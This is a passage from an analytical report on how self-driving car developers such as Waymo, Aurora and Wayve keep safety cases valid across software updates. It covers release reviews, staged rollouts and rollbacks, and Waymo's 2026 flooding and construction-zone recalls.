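The closest public substitute is Waymo's simulation of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The later 95% reduction in serious crashes fits that result. But because the simulation didn't predict a crash rate, many different outcomes on the road would have seemed to confirm it.

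## The safety case as an argument kept valid across updates

Developers use a safety case to explain why miles driven with earlier versions, simulation results and passed requirements are each relevant to a new version. Without that explanation, the evidence doesn't support a conclusion about the new version.

The basic parts of a safety case are claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the car leaves cyclists at least 1.2 metres of room". Evidence is a test result, a record or an analysis. An argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence to a claim, or from several small claims to a larger one. Arguments usually rest on assumptions, which the developer takes as true without proving them in the case. A defeater is a reason that would undermine a claim, such as the engineers having tested the car only in daylight.

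John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute sort defeaters by their target. A defeater can be a reason to think that the claim is false, that the evidence is unreliable, or that the claim wouldn't follow even if the evidence were sound.

### A case for the cyclist update

Suppose the developer has retrained the robotaxi that squeezed past a cyclist beside a delivery van. Version 1 is in service and version 2 is the release candidate. A very short case for version 2 might look like this, with invented numbers:

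| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Version 2 is acceptably safe for driverless service in Phoenix, on the current car, for its first million miles |
| Argument | Version 1 was acceptably safe apart from its close passes. Version 2 corrects them and drives no worse elsewhere, and the operator can withdraw it if this turns out to be wrong |
| Claim A | Version 2 gives cyclists beside stopped vehicles enough room |
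| Evidence for A | In simulations of 300 recorded encounters that the developer kept out of training, version 1 left less than 1.2 metres in 90 and version 2 in none |
| Claim B | Version 2 drives no worse in other situations |
| Evidence for B | In 10,000 regression scenarios, version 2 has 12 new failures. Engineers examined each one and found none that could badly hurt anyone |
| Claim C | The operator would notice a dangerous error and withdraw version 2 in time |
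| Evidence for C | A plan to start with a tenth of the fleet, and a rehearsal in which staff restored version 1 within 40 minutes |
| Assumptions | Simulated road users react like real ones, and 1.2 metres is enough room |

Writing the case down exposes a gap in claim A. Version 2 had no failures in 300 encounters, but by the rule of three, this gives only 95% confidence that it passes too closely in fewer than 1% of similar encounters. If the fleet has 2,000 such encounters a week, there could still be up to 20 close passes a week. The developer has to test more encounters or explain why 20 would be acceptable.

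### Three defeaters

A critic could object that the 300 encounters may leave out people on unusual bikes, such as cargo bikes or handcycles. If the developer found the encounters with an automatic detector like Waymo's Critic, they include only cyclists that the detector recognised, and version 2 could still pass the others too closely. To answer this, the developer could search the raw lidar data for anything that came within 1.2 metres of a moving car, have people pick out the cyclists, and run version 2 on those encounters. If version 2 handled 60 encounters with unusual bikes without a failure, the failure rate for such bikes would probably be below 5%.

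Claim B may also be false even if all 10,000 test results are correct. Version 1 rarely waited behind cyclists, so few scenarios recorded from its driving show other drivers queuing behind a waiting robotaxi. An impatient driver might pull out to pass it and hit the oncoming car. The developer would need closed-loop simulations with drivers behind the robotaxi, and test drives on streets with many deliveries. Engineers could then compare how often people overtake the waiting robotaxi with how often they overtake a human driver who waits in the same place.

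The argument itself can also be challenged, because it assumes that version 1 was acceptably safe apart from its close passes. The developer reviewed and released version 1 without finding the close passes, and the same review may have missed related faults, such as driving too close to people getting out of parked cars. If version 2 has the same faults, comparing it with version 1 won't reveal them. The developer would have to measure how much room version 2 leaves for everyone it passes, and find out why the earlier review missed the close passes.

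Some defeaters will remain without a full answer. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the developer must either address each defeater or explicitly accept it as a residual risk. For example, the developer might accept that it has too few recordings of handcycles to properly test how the software handles them. Anyone who later investigates a crash with a handcycle could then see that the developer knew about the weakness.

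### One case per release, or one for the framework

The case in the table is for version 2 only, so the developer has to write or revise a case for version 3. Similarly, the UK aviation regulator, the CAA, has a procedure for assessing a "change safety case", which covers the transitional stages of a change as well as the finished result. A robotaxi update has a transitional stage too, because during a phased rollout two versions share the streets and the same staff assist both.

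In its safety case, Waymo instead argues that its safety framework is sound across successive releases. Favarò and colleagues set out the structure of the case in 2023. For each acceptance criterion, Waymo argues that it is reasonable and that a particular method gives credible evidence of whether the software meets it. For collision avoidance, Waymo would argue that it is reasonable to require the software to do at least as well as a simulated attentive driver, and that the company's scenario tests measure this properly. In the readiness review, Waymo then applies the framework's methods to version 2.

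Waymo's executives approve an update after a readiness review. The safety case is an argument for trusting such reviews, much like an argument that a driving test is a good one, so it would be inexact to say that the safety case approved an update.

Writing a separate case for each release makes it easier to find problems with one version. If engineers forgot to rerun the cyclist encounters on version 2, the evidence for claim A would be missing or carry the wrong version number. But a weakness in the method can pass from one case to the next. If simulated cyclists are too cautious, engineers may copy that assumption into every case, especially when releases are frequent and the last case is the easiest starting point.

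People writing a safety case for the framework have more reason to examine the simulator itself, and they can spend months on it. However, such a case can't show that the review of a particular release went well. If the framework led to the right decision for 49 releases out of 50, the argument for it would be largely correct, but it wouldn't help anyone identify the bad release. Staff could also skip a group of tests for one update without changing the safety case.

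Waymo also uses the safety case to look for gaps between its methods. It maps each method for assessing driving behaviour by the severity of the harm, whether the car or someone else started the conflict, the capability under test, whether the system is working normally, and whether the method judges single events or overall rates. In the van example, the robotaxi starts the conflict by squeezing past. Waymo's collision avoidance tests cover only conflicts that others start, so Waymo would see from the mapping that it needs another method to cover this one.

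A developer could combine the two designs by keeping a long-lived case for its framework and adding a short one for whatever each update changes. Waymo's reviewers already receive reports on each release from the people responsible for each method, and those reports could supply much of the evidence for the short case.

### Which evidence an update makes stale

To keep an argument valid, a developer first has to record what each piece of evidence depends on. When that part changes, engineers can find the affected evidence and renew it. For version 2, the record might look like this:

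| Evidence | Depends on | After the policy is retrained | After a move to a new car model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist encounters | Policy, perception, simulator | Renew | Renew |
| Regression scenarios | Policy, perception, simulator | Renew | Renew |
| Track tests of the simulator | Simulator, car, situations tested | Check | Renew |
| Braking tests | Brakes, tyres, weight | Keep | Renew |
| Rehearsal of a withdrawal | Staff, update system | Keep | Check |

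Retraining the policy makes most evidence about driving behaviour out of date, so the record saves less work than it would for ordinary software. The record does still stop engineers from reusing a result by mistake. Engineers need to check the track tests even if the simulator hasn't changed, because those tests covered only some situations.

An update can also make an argument wrong without changing the wording of any claim. Kokaly and colleagues give the example of a redesigned car in which only one control unit checks the vehicle's speed before commanding an actuator. Any old argument that relied on a second, independent speed check would now be wrong. The developer wants to reuse as much of the old safety case as possible, but first has to assess which parts the change affects.

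### Safety performance indicators and UL 4600

Some claims in a safety case can become false even if the developer changes nothing, for example when a city repaints its cycle lanes or a new kind of delivery bike becomes popular. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) lists such unforeseen changes, along with frequent software updates, among the things that can invalidate a safety case.

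UL 4600, a US standard for the safety of autonomous products, requires developers to monitor whether their safety case remains valid, using safety performance indicators (SPIs). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an SPI as a measurement that reveals when part of the safety case is false. Other metrics, such as the number of rides per day, may help manage the service but are not SPIs. A measurement of how closely the cars pass cyclists would be an SPI if the safety case includes a claim about that distance and the developer sets a threshold at which the measurement would contradict the claim.

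Setting the limit takes some statistics. Suppose the case includes a claim that the cars pass too closely at most once per 10,000 cyclists, and that the fleet overtakes 20,000 cyclists a week. The claim then allows an average of two close passes a week. If the developer raises an alarm at six, chance alone would trigger it in about 1.7% of weeks. If an update made close passes four times as common, the alarm would go off in about 81% of weeks.

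During the first phase of a rollout, when only a tenth of the fleet has the update, the same indicator is much less sensitive. The developer would have to set the alarm threshold at two close passes a week to get about the same rate of false alarms, and a fourfold increase in close passes would then trigger the alarm in only 19% of weeks. Lowering the threshold would produce many more false alarms. Even without that change, a safety case with 500 claims and one such indicator for each would produce about eight false alarms a week, and staff might start to ignore them.

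An SPI can also fail to show that the claim it monitors is false if it relies on the same perception software that missed the cyclist. It needs data from a separate source, such as reports from cyclists.

UL 4600 leaves the hardest judgement about an update, how much risk is acceptable, to the developer. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard covers how to construct a safety case, life-cycle concerns and metrics, but it has no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk. The developer has to keep validating the case, so if an update makes a claim false, the developer must correct the claim or the car. But one company could accept 20 close passes a week and another none, and both could conform to the standard.

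### Aurora's public framework

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, has published the top four levels of its safety case framework. The top claim is that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Under it, Aurora places five claims:

- The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation.
- It is acceptably safe when something in it fails.
- The company evaluates and resolves every potential safety issue it has identified that poses an unreasonable risk.
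- The vehicle is acceptably safe in cases of foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- The company is trustworthy.

An update like the cyclist correction would affect at least two of these claims. It would help show that Aurora resolves the issues it identifies, and it would require new evidence that the vehicle drives safely in normal operation. The claim about resolving issues covers only issues Aurora has identified, so it could be true even if Aurora had overlooked a serious fault.

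Aurora adapts this framework into a separate safety case for each kind of operation. In *The lifecycle of a Safety Case at Aurora*, Aurora (2022) reported about 200 claims for driving with an operator behind the wheel, almost 500 for driving without one, and about 550 for driverless trucks that customers own and operate. Aurora assigns each claim to a team that must produce the evidence for it. A board of senior leaders then decides whether to go ahead, impose restrictions or postpone. Aurora's *Guiding the Industry* states that the company used the framework to validate its decision to launch driverless trucks commercially.

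If the top claim requires all 500 claims to be true, and the developer is 99.9% confident in each, the small doubts could add up to 50% in the worst case. In practice, many claims overlap or matter little, and nobody calculates confidence this way. Favarò and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it isn't yet possible to combine the risks from such different sources into one number. The final decision therefore depends on people's judgement of the whole safety case.

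Aurora gives two examples of changes that lead it to tailor a new case: a new vehicle platform and a new mode of operation, such as removing the human operator. In its 2022 account, it doesn't mention routine software releases or new routes. It does say that evidence for the case with an operator included performance reports on the capabilities its trucks needed for their commercial routes, so it would be reasonable to expect new evidence if a new route required a new capability, such as driving through a mountain pass with steep descents. Aurora also says on its framework page that it will adapt the framework to "expanded environments". But it doesn't explain how large a change to the software or the route must be before Aurora reopens a claim, which is the main question about updates.

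### Assurance 2.0 and the Wayve case study

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 as a stricter way to build safety cases. It allows only five kinds of step in an argument: making a claim more specific, replacing it with an equivalent or more useful one, dividing it into smaller claims, supporting it with a calculation, and supporting it with evidence. Side claims justify the steps, and the case formally includes defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. The aim is to be confident that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion.

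Chen and colleagues noted that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to check that a case covers everything, so they proposed a template for self-driving cars. It divides the case into requirements, testing and the period after deployment, and splits these into 15 activities, such as planning tests and managing changes. For each activity, the case includes claims about the people, tools, methods, materials and organisation, and claims that someone has checked each of these. The full template has at least 150 parts in 15 spreadsheets.

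The template first replaces the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe with the claim that it meets all its requirements. A side claim is that the requirements are complete and correct. Most of the difficulty is in this side claim, because verification does not check the requirements themselves.

Chen and colleagues applied the template to Wayve's end-to-end driving system, and one of the paper's seven authors works at Wayve. They filled in three of the 15 spreadsheets, which list 41 pieces of evidence. Of these, 17 are résumés and none is a result from driving. The spreadsheet on methods after deployment includes procedures for assessing the impact of a change, retesting and updating the safety case. The evidence for each is a document describing the procedure, and the check is an audit of that document. Wayve could therefore complete the spreadsheet without showing that it had ever revised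 its safety case after an update.

The case study shows that the template can organise the documents of a company that uses end-to-end learning. It doesn't test whether the Wayve system is safe, and its spreadsheets include no defeaters. The researchers argue that the templates make cases more efficient because software can generate the diagrams, but they left that software for future work. They also acknowledge that their qualitative checks are insufficient for complex evidence.

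The published spreadsheets illustrate the risks of templates. In the row for running tests, the claim is about the staff who set up the test environment, apparently because someone copied it from the row above. The mistake is harmless in a paper, but a real safety case would then lack an argument that the people running the tests were qualified.

### A life cycle for the argument

In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2026), Loba, Graubohm and colleagues propose a process for keeping a safety argument current, in which developers build the argument alongside the car, starting with a general pattern. During development, they fill in the pattern's blanks, remove parts that don't apply and add missing ones. After deployment, they monitor safety performance indicators (SPIs) and look for the cause of each violation.

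The developer's response depends on the cause. If the limit was based on a poor guess, the developer recalibrates it. If part of the argument is wrong, the developer revises the argument and monitors the new version. If the original pattern lacked something that every case should include, the developer corrects the pattern too, so that future projects can use the improved version.

The researchers illustrate the process with a driverless truck that travels between depots and isn't designed for heavy snow. They start from the claim that the truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its operational design domain. The supporting claims are that it recognises heavy snow, classifies this as outside its design limits and then carries out a manoeuvre to reach a safer state, such as stopping. The original pattern lacked the claim about the manoeuvre, so they add it while working through the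 example. They suggest the rate of missed snowfall and the share of successful manoeuvres as SPIs. If the truck missed too much snow, the developer might need better sensors or a narrower operational design domain.

The example shows how a developer could add to an argument and connect an SPI to a claim. It doesn't show that the process works for a real fleet, because it includes no field data, numerical limits or actual violation. It also covers only a small part of a safety case. A retrained driving policy would affect far more claims at once, and the paper doesn't work through such an update.

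A developer that changes a limit after a violation should also have to show that the new limit is acceptable on grounds other than the violation itself. Loba and colleagues expect that some violations early in commercial service will require only new assumptions or limits. That is reasonable when nobody knew the right limit beforehand, but a developer could also raise the limit every time its fleet exceeded it. If the cars pass cyclists too closely six times a week, for example, raising the limit to ten would end the violation without making cyclists safer.

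### Bias, paperwork and self-assessment

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and may leave out the rest. Gathering evidence before developing the argument can make this worse. Loba and colleagues warn that engineers who do this may end up with an argument built around whatever evidence they happen to have.

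An RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people involved had largely treated the case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe. A robotaxi developer with hundreds of millions of safe miles could make the same assumption about its next update.

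Waymo's replies to the charge of bias are partly convincing. Its template has a column for the limitations of each argument, where authors can admit what the evidence doesn't cover. It also has a column for counter-arguments, but this one is weaker because authors use it to describe alternatives and explain why they rejected them. That leaves no obvious place for a counter-argument that turns out to be correct.

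Waymo also builds its case partly from the methods it already uses. This helps keep the case from becoming a formality, because it describes what staff actually do. But existing methods then determine much of the argument, which is close to the order of work that Loba and colleagues warn about. Waymo's mapping of methods to kinds of hazard is a sensible way to offset this, provided that someone acts on the gaps it reveals.

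Companies may be tempted to treat a safety case as a paper exercise because it can protect them even if it doesn't improve the car. Loba and colleagues give avoiding liability as a main reason to have one. A lawyer may want the document to be complete and confidently worded, while an engineer needs it to make the weak points easy to find. Favarò and colleagues accept that a well-made argument doesn't imply a good driving system. A safety case is probably just paperwork if it has never changed an engineering decision, such as by leading someone to delay a release or add a test because of a defeater.

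The remaining criticism is that developers assess themselves. Waymo keeps the people who write its safety case separate from those who run the tests, and adds a further reviewer. The specialists responsible for each method also check the case for accuracy. These checks should catch many errors that the writers would miss in their own work. But all of these people work for Waymo, which benefits when a release goes ahead.

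Torc, another developer of self-driving trucks, has an outside assessor examine the framework, the arguments and the evidence for each claim, and won't deploy driverless trucks without the assessor's endorsement. This is a stronger safeguard, but the developer still hires the assessor, and an endorsement of one version becomes less relevant as updates replace the evidence behind it. Outside review can also fail, as Haddon-Cave found with the Nimrod safety case, where an independent adviser from another company had not done its job properly.

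Publishing the case would let people raise defeaters that neither the developer nor its assessor had thought of. A cycling group, for example, might ask about handcycles. So far, such a group can see only part of what it would need. Aurora has published its upper-level claims without the evidence, and Waymo has described how it builds its safety case without publishing the case itself.

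## The decision to release

A safety case can explain why an update should be safe, but people still have to decide whether to send it to the fleet. Waymo makes this decision in a readiness review, which it also holds before moving into a new area or introducing a new vehicle.

### The twelve criteria

Favarò and colleagues describe twelve acceptance criteria that Waymo's reviewers apply. The table sorts them into five groups, which are not Waymo's own.

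| Group | Criterion | What Waymo assesses | Against what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard and security analysis | System safety | Harm that could follow from malfunctions, design limits, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse | A risk target for each cause, and completion of all planned analyses |
| | Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit each weakness, and how bad the result would be | A matrix of likelihood and impact |
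| Behaviour tests | Verification and validation | Whether the release passes the checks for each requirement | A "Very Low" risk level for each requirement it hasn't passed |
| | Collision avoidance testing | Simulated conflicts that other road users start | A simulated attentive driver |
| | Rules of the road | Test scores, and how often the cars comply on the road or in simulated deployments | Minimum scores and target rates |
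| Predicted outcomes | Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity | Human drivers and earlier releases |
| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars | Target rates |
| | Vulnerable road users | Driving close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Targets that vary with the context |
| | High severity | Driving in situations where someone could be badly hurt | Minimum coverage and proficiency |
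| Issue management | Conservative severity estimates | Bugs from road driving and simulation | A decision on every bug in scope |
| | Risk management | Gaps between how the car should behave and how it does | A "very low" risk level, and deadlines for anything above it |
| Field monitoring | Field safety | Hazards that appear in service | Risks that Waymo has already accepted |

Several of these criteria concern the company's work more than the car's driving. For system safety, reviewers check that the analyses are complete and that engineers have built and verified the resulting safeguards. For field safety, they assess whether the monitoring programme is in good order.

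Waymo needs the criterion on impeded progress because a car can avoid many collisions by stopping. A robotaxi that stops whenever it is unsure might do well in simulated conflicts and still block a fire engine. Waymo can measure how long its cars stop improperly for a given amount of driving. It looks separately at stops near high-speed routes, delays to other vehicles, and cars that staff have to retrieve.

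For high-severity risks, reviewers also judge how many dangerous situations the company has yet to discover, for instance from how often new ones turn up. Favarò and colleagues don't give a formula, but statisticians have a standard one called the Good–Turing estimate. Under it, the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past events that are the only one of their kind. If 12 of a company's 1,000 recorded dangerous events are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next will be of a new kind is about 1.2%.

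Reviewers rate each bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause. A car that brushes a traffic cone at walking pace does almost no damage. But if it failed to detect the cone, it might also fail to detect a worker kneeling beside one, so reviewers should rate the bug by the possible injury to the worker.

Waymo first uses a new method for information only and may later add it to the formal review. Favarò and colleagues expect to revise the criteria as the company grows and the system takes on new uses.

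### Judgement or a single score

Waymo sets or reconfirms the target for each criterion before an evaluation begins. This makes it harder to decide afterwards that a disappointing result was good enough. Reviewers then weigh the twelve results together without a formula. No criterion formally outranks the others, but single events have blocked a release and led Waymo to restrict cars already in service.

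Waymo has good reasons not to combine the results in a single score. The results come in different units, such as collisions per million miles, minutes of blocked traffic and percentages of completed analyses. To add them up, Waymo would have to decide how many hours of blocked traffic are as bad as one broken leg, and the total would look more objective than the judgment behind it. A sum could also count the same event several times. For example, a close pass of a cyclist may affect the results for collisions, vulnerable road users and high severity. Some risks, such as a kind of cyberattack that nobody has tried yet, have no known frequency.

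Waymo could instead require a release to meet all twelve targets. If an acceptable release had a 95% chance of meeting each target, independently of the others, it would still miss at least one 46% of the time. Waymo would then have to delay nearly half of its acceptable releases, including some that correct dangerous faults, or set the targets so low that they excluded very few releases. If it allowed one miss, it would delay only 12% of acceptable releases, but it could then release software that missed the target for pedestrians.

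Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* that the company combines its test results with "careful safety and engineering judgment". The main objection to relying on judgement is that outsiders can't check whether it was careful or just an excuse to approve a release, because Waymo hasn't published its numerical targets. If Waymo approved a release that narrowly missed its target for cyclists because the other results were strong, nobody outside the company would learn by how much it had missed or why the reviewers accepted it.

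Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum benchmarks, after discussing more precisely which measures to use. That explains why there is no common standard, but Waymo could still publish the targets it already uses. It has come closest to doing so for collision avoidance, where it published the benchmark and, in 2022, the rule for passing.

Waymo could make its release decisions easier to check while still relying on judgement. It could give an outside auditor the dated targets, the results and a written reason for accepting each missed target. The auditor could then see whether the company had lowered a target or excused the same weakness in release after release. The auditor might still disagree with a decision, but would know the reasons for it.

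### Who decides

Each of Waymo's methods has an owner, who oversees it and has the technical expertise to judge its results. The owner recommends performance targets. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff prepares guidance on the targets for each planned release, and the Safety Board approves the targets, with or without changes. Each owner later writes and presents a report on how the candidate software performed. The committee considers all the reports and drafts a recommendation, and the board makes the final decision on the release. The board is also accountable for the whole process. In 2020, according to Webb and colleagues, it consisted of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams.

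The committee and the board can notice conflicts between results that no single owner would see. Suppose one owner reports fewer simulated collisions and another reports more improper stops near freeways. Someone who reads both reports can ask whether the car is avoiding collisions by stopping too readily.

A weakness of this arrangement is that the owner who recommends a target also reports whether the software met it. An owner who expects a candidate to score 96 may be tempted to recommend 95. The committee and the board have to agree to the target, but they probably know less about the method than the owner does. Senior leaders can question the technical experts directly, which helps if the leaders know what to ask. The product executives may also have launch dates to meet.

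Other reviews run in parallel and cover the staff who operate the service. If an update allows the cars onto freeways, Waymo also has to check that its staff can operate the service there and manage incidents.

The board also decides on recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives a timeline for a recall over freeway construction zones. A Field Safety Committee began meeting about the problem on April 20, 2026. The board asked for more data on June 1 and decided on a recall a week later.

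### Approval with conditions

When the Safety Board approves a release, it also decides how Waymo may use the software. It can leave a new capability out of the approved operational design domain (ODD), cap the fleet's mileage, divide that mileage between cities, and set the pace of the rollout.

A mileage cap limits the harm from a mistaken prediction. If Waymo predicts one serious crash per 50 million miles and caps a release at 5 million miles, it expects 0.1 serious crashes. If the true rate is ten times higher, the cap keeps the expected number to one. But a cap doesn't protect individual riders, whose risk per mile is the same whether the fleet drives 5 million miles or 50 million. A cap therefore makes sense when a company is unsure of its prediction, but it's a poor reason to release software the company already thinks is too dangerous.

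The choice of cities matters too. Suppose a new version makes a dangerous mistake once per 20,000 miles in torrential rain and almost never otherwise. If 1% of driving in Houston is in such rain, a million miles there would produce 0.5 mistakes on average. In Phoenix, where the share is 0.1%, a million miles would produce 0.05. The company can reduce the danger by driving more of the miles in Phoenix, but it will then take longer to find the fault.

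Favarò and colleagues say Waymo doesn't set these limits to disfavour any city. But people in a rainy city might get a worse service, and people in the first city to receive an update take on more of the uncertainty.

### A staged rollout

Suppose an update has a fault that occurs once per 500,000 miles. The fleet drives 4 million miles a week, and 5% of the cars have the update. These cars drive 200,000 miles a week, so the fault occurs 0.4 times a week on average. The chance that it occurs at least once is about 33% in the first week (1 − e^(−0.4)) and about 80% in the first four weeks (1 − e^(−1.6)).

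Someone must also notice the fault when it occurs. If monitoring catches only half of the occurrences, the chance of finding the fault falls to 18% in one week and 55% in four weeks. The table shows how these figures change as the rollout expands.

| Share of fleet | Miles per week | Average occurrences per week | Chance that it occurs within a week | Chance that someone notices within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
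| 5% | 200,000 | 0.4 | 33% | 18% |
| 25% | 1 million | 2 | 86% | 63% |
| 100% | 4 million | 8 | Over 99.9% | 98% |

A slow rollout reduces the number of times the fault occurs while people react to it. If engineers take a week to investigate and withdraw the update, the fault will occur about eight more times with the update on the whole fleet, but only 0.4 times with the update on 5% of it. A slow rollout doesn't reduce the number of times the fault occurs before someone notices it. If monitoring catches half of the occurrences, the first one it catches will be the second on average, whether that takes a day or five weeks.

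The operator can also compare the updated cars with the others. Suppose that after four weeks the 5% of cars with the update have had two events of some kind, and the other 95% have had three. If the update made no difference, each event would have a 5% chance of involving an updated car, and two or more of the five would involve one only about 2% of the time, which would be a good reason to investigate. But the comparison works only if both groups drive on similar streets in similar weather. If every updated car is in Phoenix, the difference might come from the city rather than the update.

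The 80% chance of finding the fault in four weeks applies only if the first phase includes the conditions that trigger it. If the fault occurs only on flooded roads, the cars will not encounter it in four dry weeks, however many miles they drive.

Waymo follows a rollout plan set in advance for each release, with extra monitoring in the early stages. Webb and colleagues distinguish two programmes for handling potential safety problems. The Risk Management Program handles those that staff identify before new software goes on public roads, and the Field Safety Program handles those that emerge afterwards. Employees, riders, the public and suppliers can submit reports to the Field Safety Program, which can lead to immediate action, including a full or partial suspension of the service.

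### Rolling back an update

If an update turns out to be dangerous, the operator can return to the previous version, which engineers know well and which has a record on the road. But returning to it restores the faults that the update corrected. In the invented example of the cyclist update, version 1 left cyclists too little room in 90 of 300 recorded encounters. At that rate, 2,000 encounters a week would produce about 600 close passes. If version 2 had a fault at railway crossings, the operator might do better to keep version 2 and route the cars around the crossings.

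A slow rollout has a similar drawback. While only 5% of the fleet has version 2, the remaining cars still make about 570 close passes a week. The developer has to weigh these known mistakes against unknown ones in the update. A large, well-tested correction of a dangerous fault may therefore justify a faster rollout than an update that only makes the ride smoother.

For a rollback to work, the old version must still be compatible with the rest of the system. It may not run properly if the developer has since changed its maps, its sensors or the tools that remote staff use. The developer can reduce this problem by rehearsing the rollback with the current maps and tools before it releases the update.

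Sometimes every earlier version has the same fault, and the operator can only suspend or restrict the service until engineers fix the fault. Waymo faced this choice in the spring of 2026.

### The flooded-road recall

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted. The flood swept the car away, and Waymo later recovered it, as FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reported.

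The car had detected the hazard, so better detection alone would not have corrected the fault. Waymo said the defect was that, on higher-speed roads, a car might slow but not stop after detecting a lane that was potentially too flooded to cross.

The same day, Waymo narrowed the "approved scope of operation" for all 3,791 affected vehicles. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It also paused all service in San Antonio, the longest stoppage there to date, according to Traffic Technology Today. On April 24, the Safety Board decided on a recall. By mid-May the cars were driving themselves in San Antonio again, but without riders, according to a news report quoted in the Off the Kuff blog post *Waymo recalls robotaxis for flood fixes*.

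A rollback would probably not have helped, because the recall covers systems produced since March 2022. The 2025 school-bus recall, by contrast, covered only software from the release of August 20, 2025 until that of November 5, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA.

New driving software would also have taken longer than restrictions, because engineers would have had to train and test it, then install it across the fleet. Installation alone took 12 days for the school-bus remedy (November 5 to 17) and 13 days for the construction-zone remedy (June 16 to 29, 2026). Waymo applied the flood restrictions to every car within a day. The restrictions withdrew permission to drive in certain conditions, so Waymo also had much less new behaviour to test.

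But restrictions only reduce how often the cars encounter floods. Suppose the fleet would otherwise reach 100 flooded roads a month, and the restrictions prevent 90 of these encounters. The other ten will mostly be floods that nobody predicted, and the cars will still be running the same software as the car that drove into the water in San Antonio.

A month later, on May 20, a sudden storm flooded streets across Atlanta, and an empty Waymo car got stuck in the water. Waymo said the flooding came before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before any of the company's own triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

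In the same storm, Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, got stuck three times in one ride, according to the newspaper's article *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). She said her car drove into one flooded road at normal speed and took the lane with more water under a bridge. If her account is right, the car may have had a different fault from the one in San Antonio, where the software detected the danger and slowed. A correction that made cars stop after detecting deep water would not help a car that failed to detect it.

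Waymo told the newspaper that weather alerts were only one of its inputs. It did not answer a question about how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main. Controls based on weather forecasts can't keep a car away from that kind of flood, so the car has to recognise the water and stop.

A car that is too cautious also causes problems. In early May, a Waymo car in Austin blocked a lane because of water on the road, while witnesses saw human drivers pass through the next lane without difficulty. If Waymo trained its cars to stop at any standing water, it could prevent accidents like the one in San Antonio but do worse on impeded progress. The cars need to judge how deep the water is, which is hard to do from its surface.

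Waymo suspended its service in six cities after the May storms, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). The service later resumed, but flooding disrupted it again in San Francisco on November 18, when the city centre had 2.31 inches of rain, close to its average for all of November. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced the number of cars on the road, but at least five still got stuck in flooded streets, according to the mayor's count in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). The company then suspended the service until the next day.

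Some of the cars in San Francisco may have stopped because of the water. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026) described them as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through it. One stood in a flooded crosswalk while other drivers went around it. Stopping is safer than driving into deep water, but a stopped car can still hold up an ambulance.

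When more storms approached the following week, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on November 23, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Stopping the whole service is the most reliable restriction, since a parked car can't drive into a flood on a fast road. It also leaves people without the service, and some may make the same trip in the storm with a human driver. Waymo has also restricted freeway driving while it develops a separate remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

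No clear public evidence shows that Waymo has released a final remedy for flooded roads. In a letter dated May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not supplied a remedy and required an amended report describing one. For construction zones, Waymo filed an amended report on July 2 that gave the dates of its software rollout. No equivalent report on flooding has been found, although one may exist. The Los Angeles Times article of November 23 mentions only the weather restrictions and the further software safeguards that Waymo had said it was working on.

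Waymo was right to restrict its cars on April 20, because it could do so at once and waiting would have left them exposed to a known danger. It is harder to defend relying on the same approach seven months later, if that is what the company is doing, because the Atlanta storm showed in May that forecasts and alerts can come too late. Waymo may have improved the software without calling the result a final remedy, but it has published no figures on how often its cars now stop safely at deep water.

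## Two fixes followed by the same failures

Waymo has issued software fixes for two other faults, and similar failures followed each fix. The first fault made cars drive past stopped school buses, and the second made them enter closed freeway lanes. Most of the dates in this section come from recall reports that Waymo writes and NHTSA publishes, so the causes given are Waymo's own account. Waymo reports no collisions from the school-bus fault or from the freeway events of autumn 2026.

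### The school-bus recall

When children get on or off a US school bus, its red lights flash and a stop sign swings out on an arm. Every state requires drivers to stop. Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses.

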